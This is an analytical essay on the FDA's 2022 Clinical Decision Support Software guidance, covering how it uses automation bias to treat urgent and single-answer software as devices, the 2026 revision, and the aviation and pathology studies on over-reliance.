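# The FDA's 2022 guidance on clinical decision support software and its reliance on automation bias

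## The law, the guidance and the terms

Clinical decision support (CDS) software gives clinicians information or recommendations for patient care. It ranges from reminders that a patient has missed a flu shot to programs that analyze a hospital record and propose a diagnosis. Under United States law, some CDS software is a medical device and some is not. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the federal agency that oversees medicines and medical devices, is responsible for distinguishing the two. From 28 September 2022 until January 2026, its guidance document *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2022) explained how it did so. The FDA treated software as a device if it supported urgent decisions or gave the clinician one specific answer. The reason it gave in both cases was automation bias, the tendency of people to over-rely on suggestions from automated systems.

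### What it means to be a device

A product is a device, roughly, if it is not a drug and its maker intends it for diagnosing, treating, curing, mitigating or preventing disease. Software can meet that definition without being part of a machine. Brendan O'Leary, then acting director of the agency's digital health centre, explained in an FDA webinar on 18 October 2022 that the test is the software's intended use, and its functionality as it relates to that use. The webinar, *Clinical Decision Support Software*, has the same title as the guidance.

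A device maker usually has to go through one of three FDA reviews before selling its product. A 510(k) submission, named for a section of the statute, must show that the device is substantially equivalent to one already lawfully on the market. De Novo review is for new types of low- or moderate-risk device that have no such predecessor. Premarket approval, the most demanding route, is for the highest-risk class and requires direct evidence of safety and effectiveness. Some device types are exempt from this step, and the *21st Century Cures Act* required the FDA to publish lists of lower-risk types that no longer need a 510(k). Makers of exempt devices generally still have to register with the FDA and report serious injuries and malfunctions. None of these requirements apply to software outside the definition of a device.

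The FDA applies the definition to each software function separately, so one hospital record system may contain a few device functions and many that are not devices. Congress told the agency not to regulate the non-device functions of such a product, but it may consider how they affect the device functions.

### The four criteria

President Obama signed the Cures Act on 13 December 2016. Its section 3060 added section 520(o) to the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, the main statute under which the FDA works. The new section excludes five kinds of software function from the definition of a device. Four are hospital administration, general wellness, electronic patient records, and the storage or display of test results. The fifth, in section 520(o)(1)(E), is decision support. A reporter interviewed a lawyer named Thompson for Health Data Management's *21st Century Cures Act clarifies FDA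 regulation of software* while the bill was on its way to the Senate. Thompson thought the idea behind this exclusion was common sense, because if a physician can see all the underlying information and double-check the recommendation, the software is only supporting the physician's practice.

Congress wrote the provision as one long and rather awkward sentence, which the FDA splits into four criteria. In plain words, the function must be one that its maker intends to:

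1. stay away from medical images, from signals produced by laboratory test instruments, and from signals or patterns produced by equipment that measures the body;
2. display, analyse or print medical information, whether about the patient or of a general kind, such as published studies and practice guidelines;
3. support a health care professional (HCP), or give an HCP recommendations, in preventing, diagnosing or treating a disease;
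4. enable that HCP to review the basis for the recommendations independently, so that the HCP is not meant to rely mainly on them.

The FDA calls a software function "non-device CDS" if it meets all four criteria. A function that fails any of them remains a device. *Clinical Decision Support Software* (Fulmer and Paulsen, 2022), the slides for the October webinar, gives the example of a program that reads a file of a patient's genetic variants and recommends approved treatments. The program meets Criterion 3 because it offers recommendations to a professional. It is still a device because a genetic sequence is a pattern, so the program fails Criterion 1 and, on the agency's reading, Criterion 2.

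Criteria 1 and 2 sort software by its inputs. The FDA counts a photograph taken for non-medical reasons as a "medical image" if the software analyses it for a medical purpose. A "pattern" is a series of measurements, such as a heart tracing or the readings of a continuous glucose monitor, whereas a single laboratory glucose result is medical information. The boundary between the two is unclear, and the agency acknowledges that they lie on a continuum. When a webinar participant asked for a cut-off, O'Leary instead suggested, as a rule of thumb, thinking about what clinicians might tell each other in a hallway. They might mention that a patient's blood pressure is rising, but they wouldn't recite several hundred readings. The agency has since loosened this rule slightly, so that information clinicians don't commonly discuss can qualify under Criterion 2 if accepted sources support its relevance.

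Criterion 3 limits the exemption to software intended for HCPs. The FDA defines an HCP as anyone whom a state or other governing body licenses, registers or certifies to administer health care, including physicians, nurses, pharmacists, dentists, clinical social workers and technologists. Software that advises patients or their families cannot qualify, however fully it discloses the basis for its advice. In 2022, the agency also based its exclusions for urgent decisions and single answers on the words "support" and "recommendations" in this criterion, although the statute does not explicitly state either exclusion.

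Criterion 4 is the most demanding for developers. The FDA recommends that the software or its labelling state the intended use, user and patients; list the medical information used as input; and describe in plain language how the developer built and tested the algorithm, on what data and with what results. The output should also show the clinician what is known and unknown about the patient, for instance that an expected test result was missing from the record. Developers may meet the criterion in another way. These recommendations do not rule out complex machine learning, and O'Leary said at the FDA webinar that even deep neural networks could satisfy all four criteria.

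The agency gives examples of software that does and does not count as a device. One program matches the record of a patient with end-stage kidney disease to practice guidelines and lists the treatment options. It does not count as a device, because the clinician can see which guidelines it applies, how the patient's details match their conditions and whether any data were missing. Another program, trained on 100,000 cases from ten clinical sites, suggests a list of follow-up options after a mammogram. The use is not urgent and the clinician has a list to choose from, but the program still counts as a device because the clinician cannot tell which items in the record it used, whether the developer kept the training and validation data apart, or which variables drove the recommendation.

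### "Rely primarily"

In Criterion 4, Congress required that the software enable independent review so that "it is not the intent that such health care professional rely primarily" on its recommendations in deciding about an individual patient. The word "primarily" allows some reliance, even quite a lot. The test concerns intent rather than what clinicians do. The wording does not specify whose intent counts, but device law generally looks to the maker's.

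As the statute is written, a well-documented program does not become a device just because tired hospital residents accept every suggestion it makes, provided that its maker intended them to check the suggestions and gave them the means to do so. The maker of an opaque program could not avoid device status by proving that its users are sceptical, since the program still would not enable them to review the basis for its suggestions.

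Automation bias is a claim about behaviour, so the FDA needs an intermediate step to connect it to the statute. The step is roughly that if clinicians in a given situation could not realistically check the software, a maker who sells it for that situation cannot be taken to intend that they check it. That inference seems reasonable for some products and strained for others, and much depends on how strong the behavioural evidence is.

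Even when a software function meets the four criteria, the FDA, acting for the Secretary of Health and Human Services, can bring it back under device law if it finds that using the function would be reasonably likely to have serious adverse health consequences. The FDA must publish the finding with its evidence, allow at least 30 days for comment and then issue a final order. Congress told it to weigh, among other factors, the likelihood and severity of harm if the software fails, and whether a professional has "a reasonable opportunity" to review the basis of the advice. That last factor resembles the worry about urgent decisions, and here the FDA has to follow a set procedure and support its finding with evidence. The exemption also excludes software in the highest-risk device class and software for making and transfusing blood products.

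### What a guidance can and cannot do

A guidance is an agency's published reading of the law, and it binds neither the public nor the agency. Only the statute and regulations have the force of law. The FDA states in the 2022 document that its guidances in general create no legally enforceable responsibilities, and that the word "should" in them indicates a recommendation. A company that thinks the agency has misread Criterion 3 may act on its own reading.

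It does so at its own risk, because the agency that wrote the guidance also decides whom to pursue for selling an unauthorised device. Companies in doubt can ask the FDA for a determination or a meeting. At the FDA webinar, someone asked whether products already on sale would get a grace period now that they had become devices. O'Leary answered that the guidance had not made anything a device, because the law had been in place since 2016. That is legally correct, but it would probably not reassure any developer who had read the same law differently for six years.

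The FDA published two drafts before the 2022 guidance. It released the first, *Clinical and Patient Decision Support Software*, in December 2017 and a revised version in September 2019, and received 67 sets of comments on the revision. The 2019 draft borrowed a risk scale from an international forum of device regulators and proposed not to enforce device requirements for some software that still counted as a device. Fulmer and Paulsen list both features among those the agency dropped from the final version.

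The FDA replaced that version on 6 January 2026 with *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), which it reissued on 29 January with a small correction that deleted leftover references to time-critical decisions from the discussion of Criterion 3. The statute has not changed, so the four criteria are the same. Much of the 2022 reasoning remains, including the argument for why a stroke alarm is a device. The agency kept its definition of automation bias word for word. It also kept the bar on time-critical software but moved it from Criterion 3 to Criterion 4, as Faruq and Deoras (2026) said in a March webinar, *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance*. The new text keeps 32 of the 34 examples of device software from 2022, some with altered reasons.

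### Automation bias and the other terms

The FDA defines automation bias as people's "propensity" to over-rely on what an automated system suggests, and distinguishes two kinds of error it can cause.

An error of commission is following incorrect advice. For example, a program might recommend a penicillin for a patient with pneumonia whose allergy to the drug is recorded only in a scanned letter that the program does not read. The physician could open the letter but prescribes the drug without doing so.

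An error of omission is failing to act because the system gave no prompt. For example, a pharmacist may use software that warns of dangerous drug combinations but whose database lacks a newly approved medicine. If a prescription combines that medicine with a drug it should not be taken with, no warning appears, and the pharmacist dispenses both without looking them up, which would have caught the problem.

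The second case fits the definition less well than the first because there was no suggestion to over-rely on, unless silence counts as a suggestion that all is well. The errors can also occur without the bias. A physician who weighs a wrong recommendation carefully, finds it plausible and follows it has made an error of commission, but has not obviously over-relied on anything. Measuring automation bias therefore requires knowing both how often clinicians follow bad advice and what they would have done without it.

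In the guidance, a "specific output or directive" means a single stated diagnosis, treatment or preventive step, as opposed to a list of options. Software that takes a patient's type of arthritis and ranks the available treatments produces a list. If it named only one treatment, that would be a specific output. The agency sets no minimum length for a list. Jessica Paulsen, a presenter at the FDA webinar, said that a list might have a couple of options or a great many, and that a lone recommendation to do nothing sounded to her like a specific output. A decision is "time-critical" if it is so urgent that, in the agency's view, the clinician lacks time to weigh other information. The guidance doesn't define this in minutes or hours.

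Enforcement discretion is the FDA's stated intention not to enforce device requirements against a function that may legally be a device. Officials at the FDA webinar explained that the agency does not expect makers of simple tools, such as the standard example of a body mass index calculator, to comply with whatever device rules might apply. To the maker, this can feel the same as an exemption, but it is less secure. The FDA can withdraw the policy by revising a guidance, but it cannot apply device rules to software that meets the four criteria unless one of the statutory exceptions applies. The difference has mattered more since January 2026, when the FDA extended enforcement discretion to some software that gives a single answer.

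## How the guidance argues from automation bias to two exclusions

Congress did not mention urgent decisions or the number of options on the screen in Criterion 3 (support and recommendations) or Criterion 4 (independent review). The FDA (2022) derived rules about urgency and the number of options from automation bias, in a few paragraphs under Criterion 3 and a sentence under Criterion 4. Innolitics hosts a transcript of the 2022 text online.

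### The argument as the FDA wrote it in 2022

Software meets Criterion 3 if its purpose is to "enhance, inform and/or influence" a clinician's decision, and fails if its purpose is to replace or direct the clinician's judgment. To decide which applies, the FDA considers how automated the software is and how urgent the decision is. It then uses automation bias to explain why those two factors matter.

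After defining automation bias and describing the two kinds of error, the FDA wrote that the bias "may be more likely to occur" if software offers one selected solution "rather than a list of options or complete information". The next sentence omits the "may" and states that a user who sees a single output is more likely to accept it without taking other information into account. A footnote here cites a 2004 conference paper, the only research in the document's notes.

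The guidance discusses urgency in two sentences, and again only the first is hedged. It says that time-critical decisions "may carry similar risks", then that automation bias "increases" in situations that require urgent action, because the user does not have enough time to consider other information properly.

The FDA states that this understanding of automation bias "informs" its reading of "support or provide recommendations" in Criterion 3 and of independent review in Criterion 4. To meet Criterion 3, software must not provide a specific output or directive and must not be intended for time-critical decisions. The agency reasons that software of either kind directs the professional to a specific action and substitutes for the professional's judgment.

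Under Criterion 4, the FDA discusses urgency again but not single answers. It wrote that software for a critical, time-sensitive decision cannot meet this criterion because the professional is unlikely to have time to review the basis of the recommendation.

As a series of premises, the argument runs roughly like this:

1. People tend to over-rely on suggestions from automated systems.
2. They may be more likely to do so when the software gives one answer than when it gives a list of options or complete information.
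3. They do so more when a decision is urgent, because they have too little time to consider anything else.
4. Software that gives one answer, or that serves urgent decisions, therefore replaces the clinician's judgment instead of supporting it, and fails Criterion 3.
5. A clinician making an urgent decision also has no time to review the basis of the advice, and so will rely primarily on it. Software for urgent decisions therefore fails Criterion 4 too.

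The FDA uses automation bias to interpret phrases in both Criterion 3 and Criterion 4. Urgent software fails both criteria, while software that gives a single answer fails only Criterion 3. This is odd, because Congress addressed reliance in Criterion 4, with the words "rely primarily". If single answers make clinicians over-rely on software, one would expect the FDA to raise the problem there. Perhaps it did not because Criterion 4 depends on whether the clinician can review the basis of the advice, and a clinician with a single suggestion and enough time can do that.

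### One answer or a list

The claim about single answers compares two likelihoods, so even if it is true, it justifies a categorical rule only if the difference between them is fairly large. Suppose, with invented numbers, that clinicians accept a wrong single answer 12 times in 100 and a wrong answer at the top of a list 10 times in 100. The FDA's claim would be correct, but the agency would regulate only one of two programs that carry nearly the same risk.

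A clear rule can still be useful because developers want to know before they build a product whether they will have to take it to the FDA. Counting options is also much easier than measuring how far clinicians trust them. Some companies, including the sepsis detection software maker Bayesian Health, told MedTech Dive that the clarity of the final guidance was helpful.

A developer can easily avoid this exclusion, because the FDA accepts a list of only two items and allows the list to be in order of priority. A program could put its preferred drug first, add a second that few clinicians would choose, and satisfy this part of Criterion 3. Clinicians would probably be about as tempted as before to take the first item. At the FDA webinar of October 2022, a participant named Haroon Hameed described a program that suggests different kinds of treatment, such as medication, a procedure or a brace,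 and asked whether that was enough or whether each kind needed several options. Brendan O'Leary of the FDA did not commit himself but thought the program was "on the right track". On that view, software could name just one drug if it also named another kind of treatment, such as a brace.

The FDA contrasted a single output with a list of options "or complete information", which suggests another solution. A single answer presented with the patient's relevant data, the supporting evidence and the reasons for doubt would seem to count as complete information. But a single answer fails Criterion 3 whatever information accompanies it, including everything the FDA asks makers to disclose under Criterion 4.

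Some of the agency's own examples of non-device software also appear to give a single answer rather than a list. One program notifies the clinician that a patient with asthma should not receive a non-selective beta-blocker, a type of heart drug that can narrow the airways. Another identifies a redundant test order and advises the clinician to discontinue it. A third reminds the clinician that a patient is due for breast cancer screening. O'Leary said at the webinar that part of the guidance covers product types from a 2014 federal report on health information technology, so the FDA may have wanted to leave familiar tools alone.

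The FDA might defend the beta-blocker warning by arguing that ruling out one drug leaves the clinician free to choose among the rest. That defence doesn't work for the screening reminder, which names one preventive step. These tools can also lead to automation bias, since a pharmacist can rely too much on the absence of a warning from an interaction checker.

### Urgent decisions

The FDA conflated two ideas in its sentence on urgency. The first is that people under time pressure trust machines more than they should. The second is that a clinician with ninety seconds can't read up on how a developer validated an algorithm. That limit doesn't depend on automation bias, because even a sceptical clinician needs time to check the advice.

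Under Criterion 4, the agency relied only on whether clinicians have the opportunity to review the basis for a recommendation. This is the better argument, because a maker who sells software for decisions that leave no time for review can hardly intend clinicians to carry one out.

One possible reply is that clinicians can do the reviewing in advance. This seems fairly good for a simple published score with five inputs, and much weaker for a model that draws on hundreds of items in the record. An emergency physician who has already studied a stroke score's inputs and weak points might recognise during a shift that it doesn't suit her patient, and Congress did not specify when the review has to happen. But the FDA also wants the clinician to see which of this patient's data the software used and which were missing, and nobody can look that up beforehand.

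Urgency is also a matter of degree. At the FDA webinar, Mark Sendak of Duke suggested that a developer could train an algorithm to predict far enough ahead to give a clinician time to read the relevant literature and decide. He asked whether the agency had a number of hours or days in mind. O'Leary answered that the policy set no single cut-off, because the answer depends on the condition, where the patient is in the health system and other factors. He pointed to the guidance's discussion of automation bias, which gives no figure either. He then turned to a different test, advising developers who wanted to stay outside device law to produce recommendations and avoid alarms about life-threatening conditions.

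Another participant asked whether all software for emergency departments counts as time-critical. O'Leary said that it doesn't, and that non-device software could be used in any setting, although he expected more emergency department products to fall towards the time-critical end. The agency's examples fit this answer, since software that groups standard orders for critical care admission can be non-device CDS even though the patients are very ill.

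So whether a decision is time-critical depends on a judgment about each use. That's reasonable, but the developer still has to decide, much as before, whether the clinician could realistically check the software's advice.

There is a good policy argument for the rule, though the FDA did not spell it out. Clinicians are the safeguard when they can check the software, but otherwise someone else needs to check it before it reaches them, and FDA review is one way to do that. Classifying software as a device doesn't ban it, and outside review is arguably most valuable for software used in emergencies. This argument doesn't settle whether Congress wrote that policy into the four criteria.

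### From what clinicians do to what makers intend

Inferring the maker's intent from users' behaviour is reasonable for urgent software, for the reason already given, but much harder to justify for software that gives a single answer. A program might name one antidepressant, show the studies behind the choice, list what it doesn't know about the patient and ask the psychiatrist to confirm the prescription the next day. Its maker may know that some psychiatrists will accept the suggestion without reading any of this. That doesn't mean the maker intends the suggestion as an order, just as a textbook author doesn't intend students to skip the caveats because many of them do.

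The FDA could answer that it judges intent partly by how a product functions, and that a program built to show one answer is built to direct. That answer depends on what counts as directing. A consultant who writes "I would start her on lithium" in the notes has made a recommendation in the ordinary sense, and the treating doctor can decline it. The agency's phrase "specific output or directive" puts that kind of suggestion in the same category as an instruction.

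Jessica Paulsen, who presented this part of the guidance at the FDA webinar, said the agency understood "recommendations" to mean a list of options. The plural supports that reading only slightly, because a program that makes one suggestion for each of a thousand patients also provides recommendations. In Criterion 4, Congress also wrote of relying primarily on "any of such recommendations", which seems to refer to each recommendation individually.

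### The lawyers' objection and the FDA's reply

Industry lawyers made the textual objection almost immediately. In BioWorld's *EBG's Thompson rips FDA guidance for CDS software*, the regulatory attorney Brad Thompson argued that several of the guidance's conditions, including the one about time-critical decisions, went beyond the statute and hampered both developers and the physicians who use their products.

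Thompson then petitioned the FDA on behalf of the Clinical Decision Support Coalition, an industry group, to withdraw the guidance. The group claimed that the agency had overstepped its statutory authority and that the policy would harm patients by discouraging innovation (Al-Faruque, *Industry group petitions FDA to withdraw CDS guidance*, February 2023).

*Bradley Merrill Thompson Quoted in Industry Group Petitions FDA to Withdraw CDS*, a page from Thompson's own firm, Epstein Becker Green, gives the Coalition's argument that Congress barred the FDA from regulating software that supports physicians or gives them recommendations, as long as they can see how it reached its result. The group called the guidance an "end run around" the Cures Act. According to MedTech Dive, the group wanted the FDA to make clear that software may recommend a single diagnosis or treatment, and that urgency does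 not automatically make a product a device.

The Coalition has an obvious interest in the outcome, but that doesn't weaken its point about the text. The statutory procedure for bringing individual functions back under device law lends the point some support. That procedure already covers the worry about time for review, but it requires a published finding and public comment, whereas the guidance applies a general rule to urgent software without either. The FDA could respond that the procedure is for software that meets the four criteria, and that urgent software never met Criterion 4. I think that response is at least arguable for urgency, but it doesn't justify the rule on single answers, which the agency based on Criterion 3.

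Some critics came from outside industry. Senator Bill Cassidy of Louisiana called the guidance an unacceptable departure from the Cures Act in a press release on 17 April 2024, according to Medmarc's *FDA Overhauls Guidance for Clinical Decision Support*. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) also lists the chairman of the Senate health committee among those who thought the FDA had added conditions without a clear basis in the statute. Barbara Evans, a law professor at the University of Florida, filed a second petition for withdrawal on different grounds, arguing that the guidance disregards the First Amendment, according to BioWorld's *FDA's guidance for clinical decision support draws second request for withdrawal*.

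Nobody at the webinar put the statutory objection to the officials. O'Leary came closest to answering it when he stressed that the guidance was "just about the statutory criteria", and again when he told a questioner that no product had become a device because of the guidance. By contrast, *FDA Issues Final Clinical Decision Support Software Guidance*, from the law firm McDermott Will & Emery, had predicted that the FDA would oversee many products previously classified as non-device CDS.

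Both statements can be true if the makers made the earlier classifications themselves. But O'Leary assumes in the answer that the FDA's reading is what the law had meant since 2016, which is what the Coalition disputes.

### How much the two exclusions decided

In 2022 the FDA gave 34 examples of device software, with its grounds for each, and these give a rough idea of how much it relied on the automation-bias reasoning. The agency chose the examples as illustrations, so the proportions may not match those in the market.

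Twenty-three of the 34 fail Criteria 1 and 2 because of the data they analyse, such as scans, heart tracings or genetic sequences. The FDA cited Criterion 3 against 20 of these as well, but they would have been devices without it. Two more, which suggest follow-up after a mammogram and treatments for depression, fail only Criterion 4, because they tell the clinician too little about the basis for their lists. The other nine fail on Criterion 3 alone:

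| No. in 2022 | What the software does | Grounds in 2022 | In the 2026 list |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Identifies patients with possible opioid addiction | Specific output | Absent |
| 12 | Raises an alarm for a life-threatening condition such as stroke or sepsis | Specific output, time-critical | Fails Criteria 3 and 4 |
| 23 | Identifies patients who may be having a heart attack | Specific output, time-critical | Fails Criteria 3 and 4 |
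| 24 | Predicts hospital admission for heart failure | Specific output, time-critical | Fails Criteria 3 and 4 |
| 27 | Indicates whether to start a particular drug in suspected stroke | Specific output, time-critical | Fails Criteria 3 and 4 |
| 28 | Indicates whether to transfer a patient to a major stroke centre | Specific output, time-critical | Fails Criteria 3 and 4 |
| 29 | Names one chemotherapy drug | Specific output | Absent |
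| 30 | Calculates an insulin dose for a patient with diabetes | Not for an HCP, specific output, time-critical | Fails Criterion 3 (user) and Criterion 4 (urgency) |
| 31 | Assesses the risk of digoxin poisoning and indicates the antidote | Specific output, time-critical | Fails Criteria 3 and 4 |

The insulin program would fail Criterion 3 anyway, because it advises patients. That leaves eight examples, a little under a quarter of the list, that are devices only because of the rules on single answers and urgency.

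The FDA cites time-critical use in seven of the nine examples and in four others that also fail on their data. In all eleven it also cites a specific output, so the examples never show urgency deciding a case by itself. The FDA gave no example of urgent software that offers a list, such as a program that suggests three possible causes for a sudden collapse, though such a program is a device by the wording of the rule. The opioid program and the chemotherapy program are devices solely because they give a single answer.

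The list also conflicts with the argument it illustrates. The FDA explained at the start that if an example doesn't mention a criterion, the reader can assume the software satisfies it. For the sepsis and stroke alarm, the agency mentioned only Criterion 3. Taken literally, this means the alarm satisfied Criterion 4, although the FDA had said earlier that time-critical software could not. The same conflict arises in the other ten urgent examples. The result is the same either way, since failing one criterion is enough, but the omission suggests that in 2022 the agency thought of urgency mainly as a Criterion 3 problem, where its argument was weaker.

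### What changed in January 2026

In the 2026 version of the guidance, the FDA moved its entire discussion of automation bias from Criterion 3 to the end of Criterion 4 and shortened it.

The revised guidance keeps the definition, the two kinds of error and the unqualified statement that automation bias increases in urgent situations. It drops the sentence comparing a single answer with a list, and the next sentence, about users accepting a single output as correct. The footnote to the 2004 paper, which had supported the claim about single answers, now supports the claim about urgency. The agency also deleted its statement that these two kinds of software substitute for the professional's judgment.

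The rule on urgency is now based on Criterion 4 alone. It fits better there because that criterion is about review and reliance, and a lack of time directly affects both. The move changes nothing for the products, because urgent software had already failed both criteria. All eleven urgent examples now cite Criterion 4, which resolves the conflict in the old list.

The treatment of single answers is harder to follow. They still fail Criterion 3, but the FDA's stated reason, that such software "is not intended for the purpose of supporting or providing recommendations", only repeats the criterion in negative form. The 2022 guidance supported the rule with a tentative psychological claim, which the agency has now deleted. The FDA still considers the "level of software automation", this time under Criterion 4. In 2022 those words led into the passage on single answers, but in 2026 only the passage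 on urgency follows, so developers have little guidance on what level of automation would be too high.

The FDA has softened the rule through enforcement discretion, which applies if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets all the other criteria. The agency gives seven examples. One program assigns patients with chronic low back pain to a single course of care, such as conservative treatment or referral to a spine surgeon. Another drafts a treatment plan for a patient with cognitive impairment, for the clinician to review, revise and finalise. A third summarises a radiologist's findings and adds one diagnostic recommendation based on guidelines. A fourth offers several possible diagnoses or, when the alternatives are highly improbable, just one. Of the other three, one recommends an antibiotic and two estimate risks.

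The agency pairs these with ten variants that it would still regulate, and Faruq and Deoras list which criterion each one fails. Seven fail because of the data they use. One of these, for instance, reads a brain scan as well as the patient's record. Another establishes a definitive diagnosis from images or signals, and Faruq and Deoras add that this software directs the professional's judgment. The other three fail because of urgency. The back-pain program, for example, fails Criterion 4 if it deals with acute pain after an injury, where the patient may need immediate treatment.

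The condition that only one option be "clinically appropriate" is the weak point. The FDA doesn't explain who decides this or when. The diagnosis example fits the condition well, because the software must rate the alternatives as highly improbable before it gives a single answer. The back-pain example fits less well, because surgeons and physiotherapists may disagree about the same patient, and the program is meant to choose between two treatments that are each appropriate for some patients.

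The argument is also partly circular. Automation bias does harm when the software presents one option and a different one would have been better. The condition isn't met in that case, but nobody knows this until someone has checked the answer. The FDA presumably means the condition to apply to a type of decision and not to each output, though it doesn't say so.

The 2026 changes give the Coalition part of what it asked for. The FDA will not enforce device rules in some circumstances when a program recommends a single treatment, although it still considers the program a device under the law. The Coalition got none of the changes it wanted on urgency. Medmarc describes the rewrite as a significant relaxation, and notes that the FDA issued it without a draft and that it has not provoked the kind of backlash the 2022 version did.

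The old distinction between one answer and a list still matters for products outside the enforcement discretion policy. For example, a program might pick one of four equally suitable blood-pressure drugs. Because more than one option is appropriate, the policy, read strictly, doesn't cover the program, and it is a device that the FDA may act against. If its developer changes the screen to show two of the four drugs, the program passes Criterion 3.

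## The one paper the FDA cited, and later tests of time pressure

The footnote in the 2022 guidance cites "Automation Bias in Intelligent Time Critical Decision Support Systems", a paper that M. L. Cummings wrote for a 2004 conference of the American Institute of Aeronautics and Astronautics. Cummings, a former US Navy pilot, was then at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), where she studied how people work with automated systems.

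Her paper is mainly a review with advice for designers. She drew mostly on aviation, not medicine, and her main examples of urgent work were air traffic control and military command. She argued that once people accept a computer's solution as correct, they tend to disregard contrary evidence or not look for it, and that urgency can make this worse. The FDA's 2022 sentence on single answers stays close to her wording. Its claim about urgency is stronger than hers, because it wrote that automation bias "increases" and she wrote only that it can.

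Cummings wanted computers to take over repetitive work and leave the operator an active part in the decisions, since no decision aid in such a changeable setting can be perfectly reliable. She did not propose withholding advice from people in a hurry.

### The ten levels of automation

Cummings described automation using a scale that Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank devised at MIT in 1978, in a report on remotely controlled undersea vehicles. In the short version that researchers usually reproduce, it has ten levels:

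| Level | What the computer does |
|---|---|
| 1 | Gives no help |
| 2 | Offers a complete set of options |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few |
| 4 | Suggests one option |
| 5 | Carries out that option if the person approves |
| 6 | Gives the person a limited time to veto, then acts |
| 7 | Acts, then informs the person |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the person only if asked |
| 9 | Acts, and informs the person only if its program calls for it |
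| 10 | Decides and acts alone, ignoring the person |

The FDA said in 2022 that it considers the "level of software automation" but did not define the levels. On this scale, a list of every suitable antibiotic is at level 2 and a shortlist is at level 3. Ranking the list doesn't change its level, although the top item may work much like a single suggestion. Software that names one drug is at level 4, or level 5 if it also prepares an order for the clinician to approve with a click.

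An alarm for stroke or sepsis is harder to place on the scale, because the scale covers choosing and carrying out actions, and an alarm may only report what is wrong. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens addressed this kind of problem in 2000 by rating four stages separately: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. In their scheme, an alarm automates much of the analysis but possibly none of the choice of action. But if the hospital has a fixed set of orders for every sepsis alarm, the alarm comes close to suggesting one action, which is level 4.

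The FDA's rule on single answers therefore divides level 3 from level 4. The scale ranks level 4 as more automated than level 3, but that is no reason to think that a computer starts to replace human judgment at level 4, where the person still makes the decision and carries it out. Level 6 would be a more natural dividing line, because there the computer's choice takes effect if the person does nothing.

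### The flight experiments

Two experiments are central to the aviation research behind this argument. In the better known one, published in 1999, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick had 80 students carry out a simulated flight task that included watching a set of gauges. Half had a computer aid that prompted them when a gauge needed attention, and the other half had only the gauges. The researchers told the students that the gauges were always right and that the aid was very reliable but not perfect.

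When the aid failed to prompt them, students with the aid responded to 59% of the events, while students without it responded to 97%. When the aid gave a wrong prompt, students followed it about 65% of the time, even though the gauges contradicted it. These are the errors of omission and commission that the FDA describes.

The results only compare performance with and without an aid. The students also had little at stake, and pilots or physicians might have checked the gauges more carefully.

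Layton, Smith and McCoy (1994) tested 30 airline pilots, who had to replan a flight when the weather changed. Some pilots could only sketch their own routes, and the computer worked out the consequences, such as fuel use. Others could also ask the computer for a route that met conditions they set. A third group received a suggested route automatically. In one scenario, the computer's route was poor because the program took too little account of uncertainty in the forecast. Pilots who saw that route chose it more often than pilots who could only sketch.

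This experiment is closer to the FDA's concern, because the users were professionals and the advice was a single plan. But it compared that plan with no suggestion from the computer, so it doesn't show whether a list of three routes would have helped. Neither experiment involved clinicians or was designed to vary the time available.

Some aviation research did vary time pressure. In two experiments on replanning routes, people had between 20 and 125 seconds to respond to a sudden change. Automation helped them most when the deadline was shortest. They were also reluctant to depart from highly automated suggestions, even when they could have improved on them significantly.

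Cummings later worked with Boussemart, Donmez and others on a test of time pressure, *Effects of Time Pressure on the Use of an Automated Decision Support*. Sixteen people, mostly MIT students, assigned missiles to missions. They could work by hand or ask the computer for a complete plan. In one scenario they had five minutes. In the other, new orders reversed the priorities after three and a half minutes, which left a minute and a half to plan again.

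The odds of using the automation were about twice as high in the second scenario, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.16 to 3.42. Overall performance did not differ significantly. The increase may not be due to the deadline alone, since the change of orders also gave people a reason to start again. The computer's plans always met the basic requirements, such as the right type of warhead, though they were usually not the best available. Participants therefore never had the chance to accept an invalid plan, so the experiment measured how much they used the automation, not whether they trusted it too much.

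Several participants said afterwards that they should have used the automation once the orders changed, but had been under too much pressure to think clearly, so urgency led them to rely on it too little.

### Pathologists with a ten-second countdown

The most direct test with medical professionals is *Automation Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Decision-Making under Time Pressure in Computational Pathology* (Rosbach, Ganz and colleagues, 2024), from a group in Germany. The researchers asked 28 people who work in pathology to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images. Twenty-five of them were pathologists, and just over half of the 28 had more than 15 years' experience.

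The participants first judged the images alone. Two weeks later they judged them again with an AI program's estimate on the screen. In each round, half of the images came with a ten-second countdown. The program was a real cell detector that did very well on about half of the images and made substantial errors on the rest.

The researchers counted an estimate as wrong if it fell on the wrong side of 25% tumour cells, the minimum a sample needs for direct DNA sequencing. They counted a case of automation bias when a participant's unaided estimate was on the correct side, the AI's was on the wrong side, and the participant then moved to the wrong side. This happened in 38 of 560 AI-assisted estimates, or about 7%. The countdown made no difference to the number of cases, which was 19 in 280 estimates both with and without time pressure.

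That result goes against the FDA's claim, but not decisively. With so few cases, the true change could be a rise or fall of about four percentage points, according to a simple calculation that treats every estimate as independent. A rise from 7% to 11% would matter in a hospital. The researchers acknowledge that they may have had too few cases to detect an effect.

The 7% figure is a share of all the AI-assisted estimates, including those where the AI was right and those where the participant had been wrong from the start. Experts must therefore have switched to a wrong estimate in more than 7% of the cases where they started out right and the AI was wrong. But nobody judged the images twice without the AI, so some participants might have crossed the threshold on a second look anyway.

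Rosbach and colleagues concluded that time pressure made automation bias more severe, though not more frequent. In the 19 cases under the countdown, the final estimates missed the true value by an average of 28 percentage points, compared with 19 points in the cases without it. This is weak evidence, because the errors varied so widely within each group that chance could easily produce a gap of this size, and the researchers compared the averages without a significance test.

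They had better evidence that time pressure increased reliance on the AI, whether it was right or wrong. They measured reliance as

|final estimate − first estimate| ÷ (|final estimate − AI estimate| + |final estimate − first estimate|).

Reliance is scored from 0, when the pathologist keeps the first estimate, to 1, when the pathologist fully adopts the AI's. A pathologist who estimates 20% alone, sees the AI's estimate of 40% and settles on 30% scores 0.5. *Stuck on Suggestions*, the fuller analysis by Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), reports average reliance of 0.48 without the countdown and 0.54 with it, a statistically significant difference.

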